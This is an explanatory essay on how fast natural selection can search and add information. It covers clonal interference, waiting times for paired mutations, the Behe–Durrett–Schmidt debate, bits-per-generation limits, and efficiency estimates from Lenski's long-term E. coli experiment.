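The model assumes that every beneficial mutation has the same advantage and that the supply never runs out. In fact advantages differ, and the mutations that take over in a larger population tend to have larger ones, so a larger population can speed up the search by more than the formula predicts. Desai and Fisher find that strongly harmful mutations slow the fittest cells and the rest of the population by about the same amount, which barely changes the competition between the two groups.

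### What recombination recovers

If two useful mutations arise in different lines, a sexual population can combine them in a common descendant. An asexual population has to wait for one of them to arise again in a line that already has the other. Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller proposed this as an advantage of sex in the early 1930s.

Cooper (2007), in *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations*, tested the idea in *E. coli*, using a plasmid, a small circle of DNA, that lets cells exchange genes. Recombination raised the rate of adaptation about three times as much at a high mutation rate as at a low one. We should expect this if recombination helps by keeping beneficial mutations from competing with each other. Cooper also followed one beneficial mutation that appeared in six of the high-mutation-rate lines and found that it took longer to spread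 without recombination.

If every mutation spread independently, the speed would be NUs² at any population size. In the example with 10⁷ individuals, that would be 340 times the asexual speed. No real population gets the full increase, because genes that are close together on a chromosome usually stay together for many generations. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* found that harmful mutations also slowed adaptation "appreciably but modestly" in simulations of a human-like population of 20,000.

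Recombination can't help with changes that have to happen in order. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives the example of a mutation B that brings a 5 per cent advantage, but only to organisms that also have A. While 1 per cent of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent and its chance of spreading is 0.1 per cent. Once everyone has A, B's chance rises to 10 per cent. A chain of such changes needs many successive generations, and a larger population can't make the changes happen in parallel.

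### Many genes improving in parallel

The guessing model of Wilf and Ewens, with its 390 rounds, is an extreme case of perfect recombination. The number of genes that still need improving halves every 27 rounds. With L genes and a chance of 1/K per round (1/40 in their example), the number of rounds is roughly K ln(L), so doubling the number of genes adds only 27 rounds. (Their full formula adds a correction that brings the average from 390 to about 414.)

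This logarithm applies only if the genes can spread separately. In an asexual population, changes spread one after another, so the time grows in proportion to L. At one change every 172 generations, 20,000 changes take 3.4 million generations.

Wilf and Ewens acknowledge that many favourable mutations die out by chance, but they leave this out of their numbers. Ewert and colleagues put the chance that such a mutation survives in humans at 1 per cent or less. At 1 per cent, K rises from 40 to 4,000 and the number of rounds from 390 to about 39,600. The correction is large, but the number of rounds still grows with the logarithm of L.

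The assumption that each gene can improve independently is harder to defend. If the genes had to improve in pairs, with both better versions appearing in the same round, the model would need about 14,700 rounds, or about 560,000 if they had to improve in threes. Ewert and colleagues use this stricter rule, which discards one better version of a pair unless the other appears in the same round. But in a real population, a mutation with no benefit of its own can remain for many generations, which gives the second mutation time to occur.

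### Changes that need two mutations

Suppose mutation A has no effect on fitness, and mutation B helps only in organisms that have A. A arises at rate u₁ per birth, and B at rate u₂ in carriers of A. Let N be the number of copies of the genome in the population, which in a species like ours is twice the number of individuals.

If both mutations had to happen in the same birth, the average wait would be 1/(Nu₁u₂) generations. With a million copies and both rates at 10⁻⁹, that is 10¹² generations. Durrett and Schmidt (2008), in *Waiting for two mutations*, use a result from research on how cancers begin and find that the wait is only

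1/(Nu₁√u₂)

which is 31.6 million generations with the same numbers.

The square root comes from the way a neutral mutation drifts. The number of carriers of A rises and falls like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Starting from one carrier, it has a 1/k chance of reaching k before it hits zero. A lineage that reaches k lasts about k generations and so produces about k² births. When k = 1/√u₂, that is 1/u₂ births, enough to make one B mutation likely. About one A lineage in 31,600 therefore produces a double mutant before it dies out.

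In this example, A needs to reach only about 3 per cent of the population. Biologists call it stochastic tunnelling when a population gets to the double mutant without the single mutant ever taking over.

The formula holds when N is well above 1/√u₂ and well below 1/u₁. Durrett and Schmidt ran 10,000 simulations for each of several cases. Where both conditions held comfortably, the average wait was within 5 per cent of the prediction. In smaller populations, A usually has to spread through the whole population by luck before B arises. The wait is then 1/u₁ generations regardless of population size, because a population twice as large produces twice as many A mutations, each half as likely to spread that far.

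Durrett and Schmidt apply this to binding sites, short stretches of DNA where a protein attaches to control a gene. The first mutation breaks an existing site and the second creates a new one elsewhere. They estimate that the first double mutant would take about 4,300 years to appear in fruit flies, with 5 million genome copies, and 162 million years in humans, with 20,000 copies. Of this 37,000-fold difference, a factor of 250 comes from the flies' shorter generations and about 150 from their larger population.

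These are times to the first double mutant, which may still die out. If each double mutant has a chance β of taking over, the wait for one that does is longer by a factor of 1/√β, rather than 1/β. For flies, giving the double mutant an advantage of 0.01 per cent raises the estimate to about 400,000 years. If the first mutation reduces fitness by 0.01 per cent, the fly's wait roughly doubles, and by the same formula a reduction of 1 per cent makes it about 170 times as long.

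Carter and Wagner (2002) noted that the DNA that controls genes changes quickly in flies and some other invertebrates but is highly conserved in vertebrates. They proposed that this DNA evolves through pairs of mutations that are each harmful alone but compensate for each other, which may explain the difference.

### The exchange with Behe

Durrett and Schmidt also criticised the biochemist Michael Behe, a proponent of intelligent design. In *The Edge of Evolution*, Behe had estimated that chloroquine resistance arises about once in 10²⁰ malaria parasites, and concluded that humans would have to wait 10¹⁵ years for a similar change. Durrett and Schmidt pointed out that this is about five million times their own figure for a pair of mutations in humans.

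In *Waiting Longer for Two Mutations*, Behe (2009) called Durrett and Schmidt's criticism "seriously flawed". Durrett and Schmidt (2009) answered in *Reply to Michael Behe* that the main difference between their calculations and Behe's is the square root, because Behe's assume that the two mutations happen almost simultaneously.

They are right about the mathematics of a pair whose first member is neutral. But Behe estimated his 1 in 10²⁰ from how often resistance has appeared, not by multiplying two mutation rates, so a better formula for pairs can't refute it. Resistance might be rare because the first mutation reduces fitness, because it takes more than two mutations, or because most resistant parasites die out early. Behe's mistake is to apply the figure to humans as if it held for any two mutations. The wait depends on the mutation rates, the population size and how much the first mutation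 reduces fitness, all of which differ between species.

*The waiting time problem in a model hominin population* argues that even Durrett and Schmidt's work shows that waiting for pairs of mutations was a severe problem for our ancestors. It cites a wait of 650 million years for a particular sequence of eight letters. That figure is for an exact match in a stretch of 1,000 letters that doesn't already contain a near match. Durrett and Schmidt estimate a wait of 60,000 years for the same population if seven correct letters out of eight are enough for the protein to attach.

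Both results can be correct, and the disagreement is about which one resembles real evolution. The wait for one pair chosen in advance is a poor estimate of the wait for any useful pair. If a thousand different pairs would have been equally useful, the first of them arrives about a thousand times sooner. Anyone who uses such a figure therefore needs an estimate of how many alternatives there were, which is usually unavailable.

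### Discounting a raw trial count

The table compares single improvements with a particular pair of mutations, using s = 0.02, U = 10⁻⁵ and a rate of 10⁻⁹ for each mutation in the pair. For the two smaller populations, the asexual figure is the wait for a successful mutation plus the time that mutation takes to reach a large share of the population.

| Population (genome copies) | Generations per accepted change, asexual | Generations per accepted change, no interference | Generations until a particular pair appears |
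|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 5,150 | 5,000 | 10⁹ |
| 10⁵ | 430 | 50 | 3 × 10⁸ |
| 10⁷ | 172 | 0.5 | 3 × 10⁶ |
| 10⁸ | 135 | 0.05 | 3 × 10⁵ |

Large populations gain most on changes that require a pair of mutations. In an asexual population of 10⁸ copies, such a pair arrives a thousand times sooner than in one of 10⁵, while single improvements are about three times as frequent.

To discount a raw count of trials:

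1. Split the count into a population size and a number of generations. Use the effective population size, and keep separate species separate, because they don't share their mutations.
2. Compare NU with 1/ln(Ns). If NU is much smaller, mutations rarely compete and no discount for interference is needed.
3. If NU is larger and reproduction is asexual, replace N with v/(Us²), where v comes from the Desai–Fisher formula. This is the size of a population that would adapt equally fast if its mutations never competed. In the example, 10⁷ individuals count as 29,000 and 10¹⁰ count as 53,000.
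4. For a sexual population, use the result of step 3 as a lower limit and N as an upper limit.
5. If the change needs two mutations and the first is useless alone, use the waiting-time formula instead. The whole of N counts as long as it is between 1/√u₂ and 1/u₁.

For example, 10¹⁶ asexual trials could be 10¹⁰ individuals over a million generations or 10⁷ individuals over a billion generations. With the same s and U as before, the larger population accepts about 10,600 changes and the smaller one about 5.8 million.

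## Bounding the information that selection can add in a generation

The number of accepted changes is an uneven measure of selection, because some may be accidents that made no difference and others would almost never have happened without selection. Several researchers have therefore measured the result of selection in bits, and some have argued that a population can gain only about one bit per generation.

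Suppose we could run the same population's history many times, first with selection and then with only mutation and chance. If selection always produces the same letters at ten DNA positions, where chance alone would make all four letters equally likely, it has added 20 bits, two for each position. Weak selection adds less. If a position has two versions, and selection makes the better one turn up in 75 per cent of histories instead of 50, it has added 0.19 bits. The general formula is

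D = Σψ log₂(ψ/φ)

where ψ is the probability of an outcome with selection, φ is its probability without selection, and the sum runs over all outcomes.

Other definitions give very different numbers for the same event. Take a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage that arises in one of a million asexual organisms:

- Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measures how improbable the result would be by chance. A mutation with no effect would take over one time in a million, so a takeover is worth log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits.
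- Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a definition from his 1995 paper of the same name, which measures how far selection has reduced the variety of traits in a species. If everyone had brown eyes before and everyone has blue eyes afterwards, the gain is zero.
- The physicist David MacKay, in a model of 1999, counts the positions in the genome that are in their better state. The gain is 1 bit.
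- Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, use the formula for D, which also takes in the histories where the mutation dies out. With a 2 per cent chance of spreading, each such mutation adds 0.26 bits on average.

Two limits in bits per generation can therefore disagree without contradicting each other.

### Haldane's cost and Kimura's estimate

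In *The Cost of Natural Selection* (1957), the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane asked how many deaths it takes to replace one version of a gene with another. If the new version has a share p and carriers of the old one survive less often by a fraction s, then in each generation a fraction s(1 − p) of the population dies because of the old version, and the new version's share rises by about sp(1 − p). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the deaths per unit increase in p, which are 1/p times the population size. Adding these up over the whole replacement, from a starting share p₀, gives a total of ln(1/p₀) times the population size. This total doesn't depend on s, because weaker selection kills fewer organisms per generation but takes more generations.

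For a mutation that starts as one copy in a million, total deaths come to 13.8 times the population. Haldane took 30 times the population as typical for species with two copies of each gene. If such deaths can remove a tenth of the population per generation, one substitution takes 300 generations on average. The 1 to 1.7 million generations since the first apes would then leave time for only about 3,300 to 5,700 substitutions.

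Kimura converted this cost into bits of information. The mutation in the example has a cost of 13.8 and adds 20 bits, so the cost per bit is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The rate at which a population gains information is therefore proportional to its substitutional load, the fitness it loses while better versions are replacing worse ones. Kimura put this load at 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that animals had accumulated about 10⁸ bits since the start of the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago by his dating. The load is the weak point of this estimate, because he derived it from a theoretical principle that genetic load is as small as possible rather than measuring it.

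Both calculations add up the deaths needed for selection on each gene, as if each death counted towards only one gene. But an animal that dies young may carry the worse versions of a hundred genes, and its death helps to remove all of them. Many species also lose most of their young anyway, so selection needn't add to the number of deaths.

### Worden's speed limit

If a pair has n offspring and two survive, Worden's limit is log₂(n/2) bits per generation, which is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen.

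In one of Worden's examples, half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown. If blue-eyed individuals survive 20 per cent better, the species will eventually have only blue eyes and will have gained one bit. It takes 25 generations for the blue-eyed share to reach 99 per cent, so the gain is about 0.04 bits per generation. The limit covers all traits together, so each bit gained for the immune system leaves one fewer for the brain.

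The limit is easy to show for asexual reproduction without mutation. Most of the 1995 paper extends it to sexual reproduction and divided populations, and Worden concedes that this part isn't rigorous. He also allows short-term exceptions. For example, if moles had stopped developing eyes but kept the genes for building them, their descendants could regain these complex organs within a few generations.

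Worden concludes that the human brain has gained very little new design information in the past 2 million years compared with what mammalian brains already contained. At one bit per 20-year generation, the whole body would have gained 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, in that time.

### MacKay's model with and without sex

MacKay came to a very different result for sexual species. In his model, a genome is a string of G positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. With G = 10,000, the calculation goes like this:

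1. Every position starts out good or bad at random. The average genome has 5,000 good positions, with a standard deviation of √10,000/2 = 50.
2. The organisms pair up and have enough children to double the population. In the simplest version, a child takes each position from either parent at random. The children also average 5,000, with a spread of about 50.
3. The less fit half of the children die. The upper half of a normal distribution averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the survivors have about 5,040 good positions.
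4. The survivors differ less from one another, with a spread of only 30. When they mate, their genes are reshuffled, and the spread among their children goes back up to about 40. The next round of deaths therefore adds another 33 or so.

The gain soon settles at about 31 good positions per generation, then falls slowly as bad positions become rare. The gain is proportional to √G because the spread is, so a genome of 10⁸ positions would gain about 3,100 good positions per generation.

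Without sex, children differ from their parents only by mutation. Suppose three-quarters of the positions are already good, and each child has M mutations. Three out of four mutations then do harm, so mutation lowers the average number of good positions by M/2, while selection on the resulting differences can raise it by about √M. The net gain is largest at M = 1, where it is half a position per generation. More mutations would increase the variation available to selection, but the added harm would exceed the added benefit. A longer genome doesn't increase this gain, whereas the sexual population at the same stage gains 27 positions per generation with G = 10,000 and 2,700 with G = 10⁸.

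A good position can add less than one bit of information. After the first generation, each position is good with a probability of 50.4 per cent, and the formula for D gives 0.46 bits for the extra 40 good positions. But each additional good position adds more information as the odds move away from even. When three-quarters of the positions are good, gaining another 27 adds about 43 bits. MacKay's sexual population therefore gains more than one bit per generation by this stricter measure too, though not at the start.

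When the fitter half survives, only the ranking matters, and ranking by a product of factors is the same as ranking by the sum of their logarithms, as long as no factor is zero. This weakens Worden's objection that additive fitness is an absurd assumption. He argues that fitness is at the very least a product of many factors, because a chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs every enzyme to work. MacKay also got the same √G result in simulations where fitness depended partly on pairs of positions.

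Worden's other objections are more serious. Whether a DNA letter is good often depends on the letters around it, as in a folded protein. Good variants are also rare and have to arise first, whereas half of MacKay's starting population has the good version at any given position. The √G rate describes how fast selection sorts variation that already exists, and that variation runs out. Every position is good after about 250 generations with G = 10,000, and after about 25,000 with G = 10⁸, so multiplying the initial rate by a billion generations would be meaningless.

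### Yudkowsky's version and its corrections

Many readers outside biology know the speed limit from Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to reproduce, selection has reduced 16 possibilities to 2, which gives 3 bits of information. Yudkowsky estimates roughly 1 bit per generation for mammals and stresses that this is the total for the whole gene pool.

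He then estimated how much information selection can protect from copying errors. Mammals make about one error per 10⁸ DNA letters per generation. He argued that, in the long run, removing each harmful mutation takes one death, so selection can't protect more than about 10⁸ letters. At two bits per letter, the meaningful part of the human genome would fit into 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky's own simulation of a sexual population failed to match this result. Wei Dai, who rewrote the program, reported that the information a population could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which might allow the entire genome to be meaningful. Yudkowsky added notes to the post withdrawing his calculation of the 25-megabyte bound, but he still thought that about one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution.

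MacKay's reasoning explains the inverse square. Suppose an average genome carries 10,000 harmful mutations, and the half of the population with more of them dies in each generation. The standard deviation would be about 100 without selection, but selection keeps it at about 78. Selection then lowers the average by 0.8 × 78, or about 60, so the population can withstand about 60 new harmful mutations per child, because each death removes many mutations at once. If the mutation rate falls tenfold and the genome becomes a hundred times longer, each child gets ten times as many new mutations, but the spread is also ten times as large, so selection removes ten times as many.

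Without recombination, the original bound still roughly holds. If half of the offspring die, a line free of harmful mutations can last only if at least half of its offspring have no new ones, which limits the average to 0.69 new harmful mutations per genome. At 10⁻⁸ errors per letter, this limit corresponds to about 70 million letters. The result for sexual populations assumes that the number of harmful mutations strictly determines which individuals die, but in nature many deaths have nothing to do with genes.

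### A general bound

Hledík and colleagues proved a limit that covers both kinds of reproduction. They define information at three levels: the mix of genotypes in a population, the genotype of one randomly chosen member, and its traits. The first is always at least as large as the second, and the second at least as large as the third, so a limit on the first limits all of them. In one generation, the population-level information can rise by at most

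kN⟨C⟩

bits. N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on the choice of both parents. C is the cost of selection, Σxw log₂ w, where x is each genotype's share and w is its fitness relative to the average. The angle brackets denote an average over the states the population could be in.

In the flask of 1,000 bacteria, where 10 per cent have a 10 per cent advantage, C is 0.0006 bits and the limit is 0.6 bits for that generation. If the less fit half of a population dies, w is 2 for the survivors and 0 for the rest, so C is 1 bit. The limit for 1,000 sexual organisms is then 2,000 bits per generation. MacKay's 43 bits are well below that limit.

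The older limits amount to C, without the factor N. According to Hledík and colleagues, Kimura and Worden got these stricter limits because they left out chance. When selection is weak, it slightly biases the choice of every parent, and the information from these N small biases can add up to N times C. When selection is so strong that a single mutant leaves all the offspring, every choice of a parent has the same result, so the gain is only C.

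In most cases the actual gain is far below the new limit. For the mutation with a 1 per cent advantage in a million organisms, the limits over all generations add up to about 144 bits, but the actual gain is 0.26 bits. Most of the selection makes the mutation spread faster, which does not affect the final result.

Hledík and colleagues calculate how much information selection can maintain, but they have no general proof. With a mutation rate of μ per position, strong selection on single positions maintains about 0.69/μ bits per unit of cost, and weak selection maintains up to N/(μ(1 + 4Nμ)). For μ = 10⁻⁸ and N = 10,000, these are 7 × 10⁷ and 10¹² bits per unit of cost, though the whole human genome can hold only 6 × 10⁹ bits.

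They tested the second formula by simulating 40 organisms with 1,000 freely recombining positions, each with a 1 per cent effect on fitness. Selection kept each position slightly better than random, at 0.088 bits, for a total of 88 bits at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation. That is 71,000 bits per unit of cost, close to the 74,000 that the formula gives. Populations without recombination maintained less information at the same cost. Watkins, in *Precision of adaptation*, likewise finds a much higher capacity for sexual populations, but adds that they can use it only if the information is spread over many positions.

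### From a rate to a ceiling

Multiplying a limit per generation by the number of generations gives a ceiling on the total information selection can add. The table uses the generation counts given earlier for the human line, with 8 bits to a byte.

| Start of the count | Generations | At 0.29 bits each | At 1 bit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cells | 1.5 × 10⁹ to 8 × 10¹¹ | 54 MB to 29 GB | 190 MB to 100 GB |
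| First animals | 3 × 10⁸ to 2 × 10⁹ | 11 to 72 MB | 38 to 250 MB |
| First apes | 1 to 1.7 × 10⁶ | 0.04 to 0.06 MB | 0.13 to 0.21 MB |

To compare these ceilings with the genome, we need to know how much of it selection has shaped. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, start from the finding that changes to at least 7 per cent of the human genome typically reduce fitness. If the whole genome is 700 megabytes, at two bits per letter, that share is 49 megabytes. Hledík and colleagues cite a study that found less than 15 per cent of the genome to be under detectable selection, which is at most about 110 megabytes by the same count.

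Peck and Waxman consider this way of counting unreliable. On a landscape with completely random heights, a population with a genome of 5 million letters gets stuck on a local peak after about 17 beneficial changes. Any further change would do harm, so the count gives 10 million bits, even though selection altered so few letters. About one genotype in 15 million is a peak on such a landscape, so if all peaks are equally likely endpoints, selection has added only about 24 bits. Real landscapes are less extreme, but nobody knows how large the error is for the human genome. The count can also be too low. Hledík and colleagues point out that regions without detectable selection could together hold considerable information in weakly selected positions.

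Peck and Waxman propose a different measure, called reproductive information. It measures how much our uncertainty about an organism's characteristics falls when we know the theory of natural selection and the fitness of every type. They have not yet calculated it for the human genome.

At one bit per generation since the first cells, the ceiling is above both estimates of functional content. Kimura's rate with the lowest generation count gives 54 megabytes, just above the lower estimate and below the higher one. The comparison therefore gives no good reason to think evolution lacked the time to produce the human genome. The rows that start later limit only what selection has added since then, so they shouldn't be compared with the whole functional genome, much of which is older than animals.

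The choice of limit matters most for recent evolution. Hledík and colleagues give an example with an effective population size of 10,000, k = 2 and a cost of 0.03 bits, which gives a limit of 600 bits per generation. This limit already includes the factor N, so multiplying it by the number of organisms would count the population twice. A million generations would then allow 6 × 10⁸ bits, or 75 megabytes, about a tenth of the genome's capacity. The one-bit limit allows 0.13 megabytes over the same period. Worden's limit doesn't prove that the human brain contains little new design information, though he may be right.

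Hledík and colleagues say that a gain of 6 × 10⁸ bits is unlikely, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains. Much of selection also consists of removing new harmful mutations. The 100-gigabyte ceiling at the top of the table is more than a hundred times what the human genome can hold. Dividing the 49 megabytes by the number of generations since the first cells gives an average net gain of 0.0005 to 0.26 bits per generation. Selection may have added far more than 49 megabytes in total, since lineages lose old adaptations while they gain new ones.

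## Measuring the efficiency of the search in bacteria

Finding out how much selection achieves in practice requires watching a population evolve. Two measures of efficiency are useful. The first is the number of trials per accepted beneficial change, meaning how many organisms live for each beneficial mutation that spreads. The second is the fitness gained per generation. Converting one into the other requires more data, because a late beneficial mutation may add much less fitness than an early one.

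### Twelve flasks since 1988

The best data come from the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, from which Ascensao and colleagues took their five mutations. The biologist Richard Lenski started it on 24 February 1988 with 12 almost identical populations of *E. coli*. Each lives in 10 ml of liquid medium with a little glucose. Every day a researcher moves 1 per cent of the liquid into fresh medium, where the cells double about 6.6 times, a hundredfold increase, before the glucose runs out.

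Every 500 generations (75 days), the team freezes samples. The cells start growing again when thawed, so researchers can make evolved bacteria compete with their ancestors or restart a population from an earlier point.

*Return of the coli* (Barrick 2025) reports that the team restarted the experiment at Michigan State University on 10 September 2025, at 82,000 generations, and froze the 82,500-generation samples that November. If nothing has interrupted the daily transfers since, the count was about 84,600 in early October 2026. Contamination has left the Ara−3 population 2,500 generations behind the others, according to Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations*.

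### From cells to mutations

Izutsu and colleagues put the population at 5 × 10⁸ cells at the end of each day and the mutation rate at about 10⁻¹⁰ per DNA letter. The genome has about 4.6 million letters. For one flask, the calculation goes like this:

1. The population grows from 5 million to 500 million cells, so 495 million new cells arise each day.
2. Each new cell has on average 4.6 million × 10⁻¹⁰ = 0.00046 single-letter mutations, which makes about 228,000 mutations a day.
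3. There are 13.8 million possible single-letter changes, so any particular one arises about once in 61 days.
4. Trying all of them takes longer, because most new mutations repeat old ones. If all changes are equally likely, the wait is 61 × (ln(13.8 million) + 0.58), or about 1,030 days. That is 6,800 generations.

The mutation rate in step 2 is about a sixth of what Drake's rule gives, so these waits are longer than the rule would suggest. Their accuracy also depends on that rate, which is rounded. Izutsu and colleagues put the whole-genome rate at about 0.001, which would halve the waits.

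Most new mutants never reach the next flask. About half of them arise in the last doubling of the day, and each of these has only a 1 or 2 per cent chance of being in the drop that the researcher transfers. A mutant that arises in the first hour has a much better chance because it leaves dozens of descendants. Overall, about 4 per cent of the day's 228,000 new mutations, or roughly 9,500, survive their first dilution. A particular single-letter change therefore survives only about once in four years, and it would take about 67 years for every such change to survive at least once. The experiment has produced each change many times, as is commonly claimed, but each has had far fewer chances to compete for more than a day.

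In an experiment with 48 populations over 150 days, Izutsu and colleagues found that fitness rose more with hundredfold and thousandfold dilutions than with eightfold ones, even though an eightfold dilution in theory saves nearly the largest possible number of beneficial mutations. A thousandfold dilution allows about ten generations a day, compared with three for an eightfold one, so selection has more time to act on the mutants that survive. Losing most of the beneficial mutations has little effect on the search when such mutations are common.

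### Trials per accepted change

The team published its first genome sequences from the experiment in 2009. A cell from one population had 45 mutations after 20,000 generations, accumulated at a steady pace. At that pace, a cell from generation 50,000 would have had about 112. That figure is an extrapolation, because the population later became a mutator, with defective DNA repair and a much higher mutation rate. A cell from generation 40,000 already had 653 mutations.

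Some of the 112 would have spread by luck. Neutral mutations spread through a population at the same rate as a single line of descent acquires them, because population size cancels out, as it did for the first mutation of a pair. If every letter in the genome were neutral, 50,000 generations would produce 50,000 × 0.00046 = 23 accepted changes. That leaves about 89 that selection probably favoured, although some may have spread only because they were in the same cell as a useful mutation.

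Tenaillon, Barrick and colleagues (2016) support this split in *Tempo and mode of genome evolution in a 50,000-generation experiment*. They sequenced 264 genomes and concluded that most accepted mutations were beneficial in populations with the original mutation rate, though the beneficial share fell as fitness rose.

It takes 7,530 days to reach generation 50,000, during which one flask produces 3.7 × 10¹² cells. Dividing by 89 gives about 42 billion cells, or 560 generations, per accepted beneficial change. In 2013, Michael Wiser and colleagues estimated from the experiment that 1.7 new cells in a million carry a beneficial mutation, the rate that Izutsu and colleagues use in their simulations. Combining the two figures shows where the trials go:

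| Stage | Number per accepted beneficial change |
|---|---|
| Cells born | 42 billion |
| Single-letter mutations | 19 million |
| Beneficial mutations | 71,000 |
| Beneficial mutations that survive the first dilution | 3,000 |
| Accepted beneficial changes | 1 |

With an average advantage of 1.2 per cent, about nine in ten of the 3,000 die out by chance in later dilutions. About 300 start to grow steadily, and all but one lose to other lines through clonal interference. The number of beneficial mutations is the least certain entry, because it is based on the assumption that the supply at the start of the experiment never changed.

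The figure of 42 billion could easily be too low. Before the team sequenced any genomes, Lenski estimated that only 10 to 20 beneficial mutations had spread in each population by generation 20,000, which corresponds to 75 to 150 billion cells per beneficial mutation.

Using the wrong count of mutations leads to larger errors. Infection Control Today reports that the 264 genomes contained more than 14,000 changes across the 12 populations. That averages about 1,200 per population, ten times the figure for a normal one, because about half of the populations became mutators. Counts of detected mutations are also too high, because they include mutations that become fairly common and then die out. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* uses 1,464 mutations found within genes in the six populations that did not become mutators, or 244 per population.

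Having many trials does little to make a neutral mutation common, as one unusual case shows. Six of the populations descend from a strain with a single changed letter of DNA that lets it use arabinose, a sugar that isn't in the flasks. The change also turns colonies white instead of red on a test plate. At the normal mutation rate, the exact reverse mutation should have arisen about 200 times in each of these populations. Alexa Morton, who managed the lab, writes on Barrick's website for the experiment that nobody had seen it become common until 2024. At generation 80,000, a mutator population produced one red colony among about a hundred white ones. By generation 80,767, all 54 colonies were red. The mutation has no effect on fitness in the flasks, so Morton infers that it spread along with one or more beneficial mutations.

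### Fitness gained per generation

To measure fitness, the team grows evolved bacteria and a reference strain in the same flask and divides the evolved bacteria's growth rate by the reference strain's. A fitness W of 1.7 relative to the ancestor means the evolved bacteria double 1.7 times for every doubling of the ancestor. *The stagnation paradox* warns that W does not measure how well the evolved bacteria do alone. When grown separately, the evolved populations produce fewer cells than the ancestor, although the cells are larger.

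In their 2013 study, Wiser and colleagues also fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. With t as the number of generations, they are

Plateau: W = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

Power law: W = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

The plateau curve can never rise above 1.7007, while the power law keeps rising, ever more slowly, and passes that value at about generation 52,000. Both fit the data well, but the power law fits much better. When Wiser and colleagues fitted the curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law also predicted the later generations accurately, while the plateau curve predicted too little improvement.

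*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) tested both curves on 10,000 further generations, with more than 1,100 new competitions. From generation 40,000 to 60,000, the plateau curve predicted a gain of 1.3 per cent and the power law 3.9 per cent. The nine measurable populations gained 5.1 per cent on average. This rules out the plateau that Wiser's team had fitted, but not every limit, since a curve with a higher plateau might fit as well. Under the power law, W would reach 2 at about generation 286,000, after 118 years of daily transfers.

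The power law also shows how the cost of an improvement rises:

| Generations | W at the end | Gain per 1,000 generations | Cells born per gain of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2,000 | 1.26 | 0.130 | 6 billion |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | 1.46 | 0.025 | 30 billion |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 1.55 | 0.010 | 76 billion |
| 20,000 to 50,000 | 1.70 | 0.005 | 160 billion |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 1.72 | 0.003 | 250 billion |

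A gain that took 6 billion cells at the start takes about 40 times as many after 50,000 generations, so a single average for the whole experiment would be misleading for both its beginning and its end.

Wiser's team explained the slowdown with a model that combines clonal interference with diminishing returns, in which a beneficial mutation helps less in a cell that is already fitter. The model also correctly predicted that mutator populations would improve faster.

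### The choice of fitness measure

In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) reanalysed the competition data to see how much the results depend on the definition of fitness. Lenski's measure divides by the ancestor's growth, so it is a gain per generation. Other researchers use the gain per growth cycle, which is the natural log of the evolved strain's growth factor minus the natural log of the ancestor's.

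The two measures can rank two strains' fitness differently. Suppose strain A multiplies 160-fold in a day while the ancestor competing with it multiplies 40-fold, and strain B multiplies 100-fold while its ancestor multiplies 26-fold. Per cycle, A has the larger advantage, 1.39 compared with 1.35 for B. Per generation, B has the larger advantage, 0.41 compared with 0.38 for A, because B's ancestor doubled fewer times. The ancestor can double fewer times if B uses more glucose to make each cell and so leaves less for it.

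Fink and Manhart found the same long-term trend in the experiment by both measures. But the ranking of the 12 populations, including which one was fittest, differed between the measures at almost every time point. The falling return on trials therefore holds under either measure, while a claim that one population searched more efficiently than another may depend on which is used.

### Steady change in the DNA

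For *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017) sequenced whole populations every 500 generations, which lets researchers follow mutations that rise and then disappear. They found signs of rapid adaptation throughout, with several beneficial mutations competing at once. Mutations kept accumulating at an almost steady rate even as fitness gains slowed, as *Dynamics of genetic variation in transcription factors* also notes.

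Efficiency therefore stayed roughly constant when measured by trials per accepted change, but fell sharply when measured by the fitness gained from each change. For most of evolutionary history, researchers have only DNA sequences, and they could easily mistake a steady rate of substitution for steady improvement.

Good and colleagues also found that in most populations, two lines of bacteria coexisted for thousands of generations, even though the medium never changed. A mutation in one line can't spread to the other, so in these flasks we have to count accepted changes within each line.

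These data can also be used to check the Desai–Fisher formula. With daily dilution, the effective population size is about 5 million × 6.64, or 33 million. For the values of U and s used by Izutsu and colleagues, the formula predicts one accepted change every 390 generations, compared with the 560 estimated above. This agreement is good for such a simple model, but it is partly a coincidence. The formula underestimates the fitness gain in the first 2,000 generations by a factor of nearly four, because the mutations that took over early had much larger advantages than the average. By generation 50,000, it predicts almost three times the actual gain (measured as the logarithm of W), because it leaves out diminishing returns.

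### The flask that learned to eat citrate

The medium also contains about 11 times as much citrate as glucose. The citrate is there to help the cells take up iron, and *E. coli* normally can't eat it when oxygen is present. In January 2003, after about 33,000 generations, the flask of population Ara−3 turned unusually cloudy because its bacteria had begun to live on citrate and were reaching much higher numbers. The team found citrate eaters in frozen samples from as early as generation 31,500. As of Lenski and his colleagues' 2015 paper, no other population had evolved this ability.

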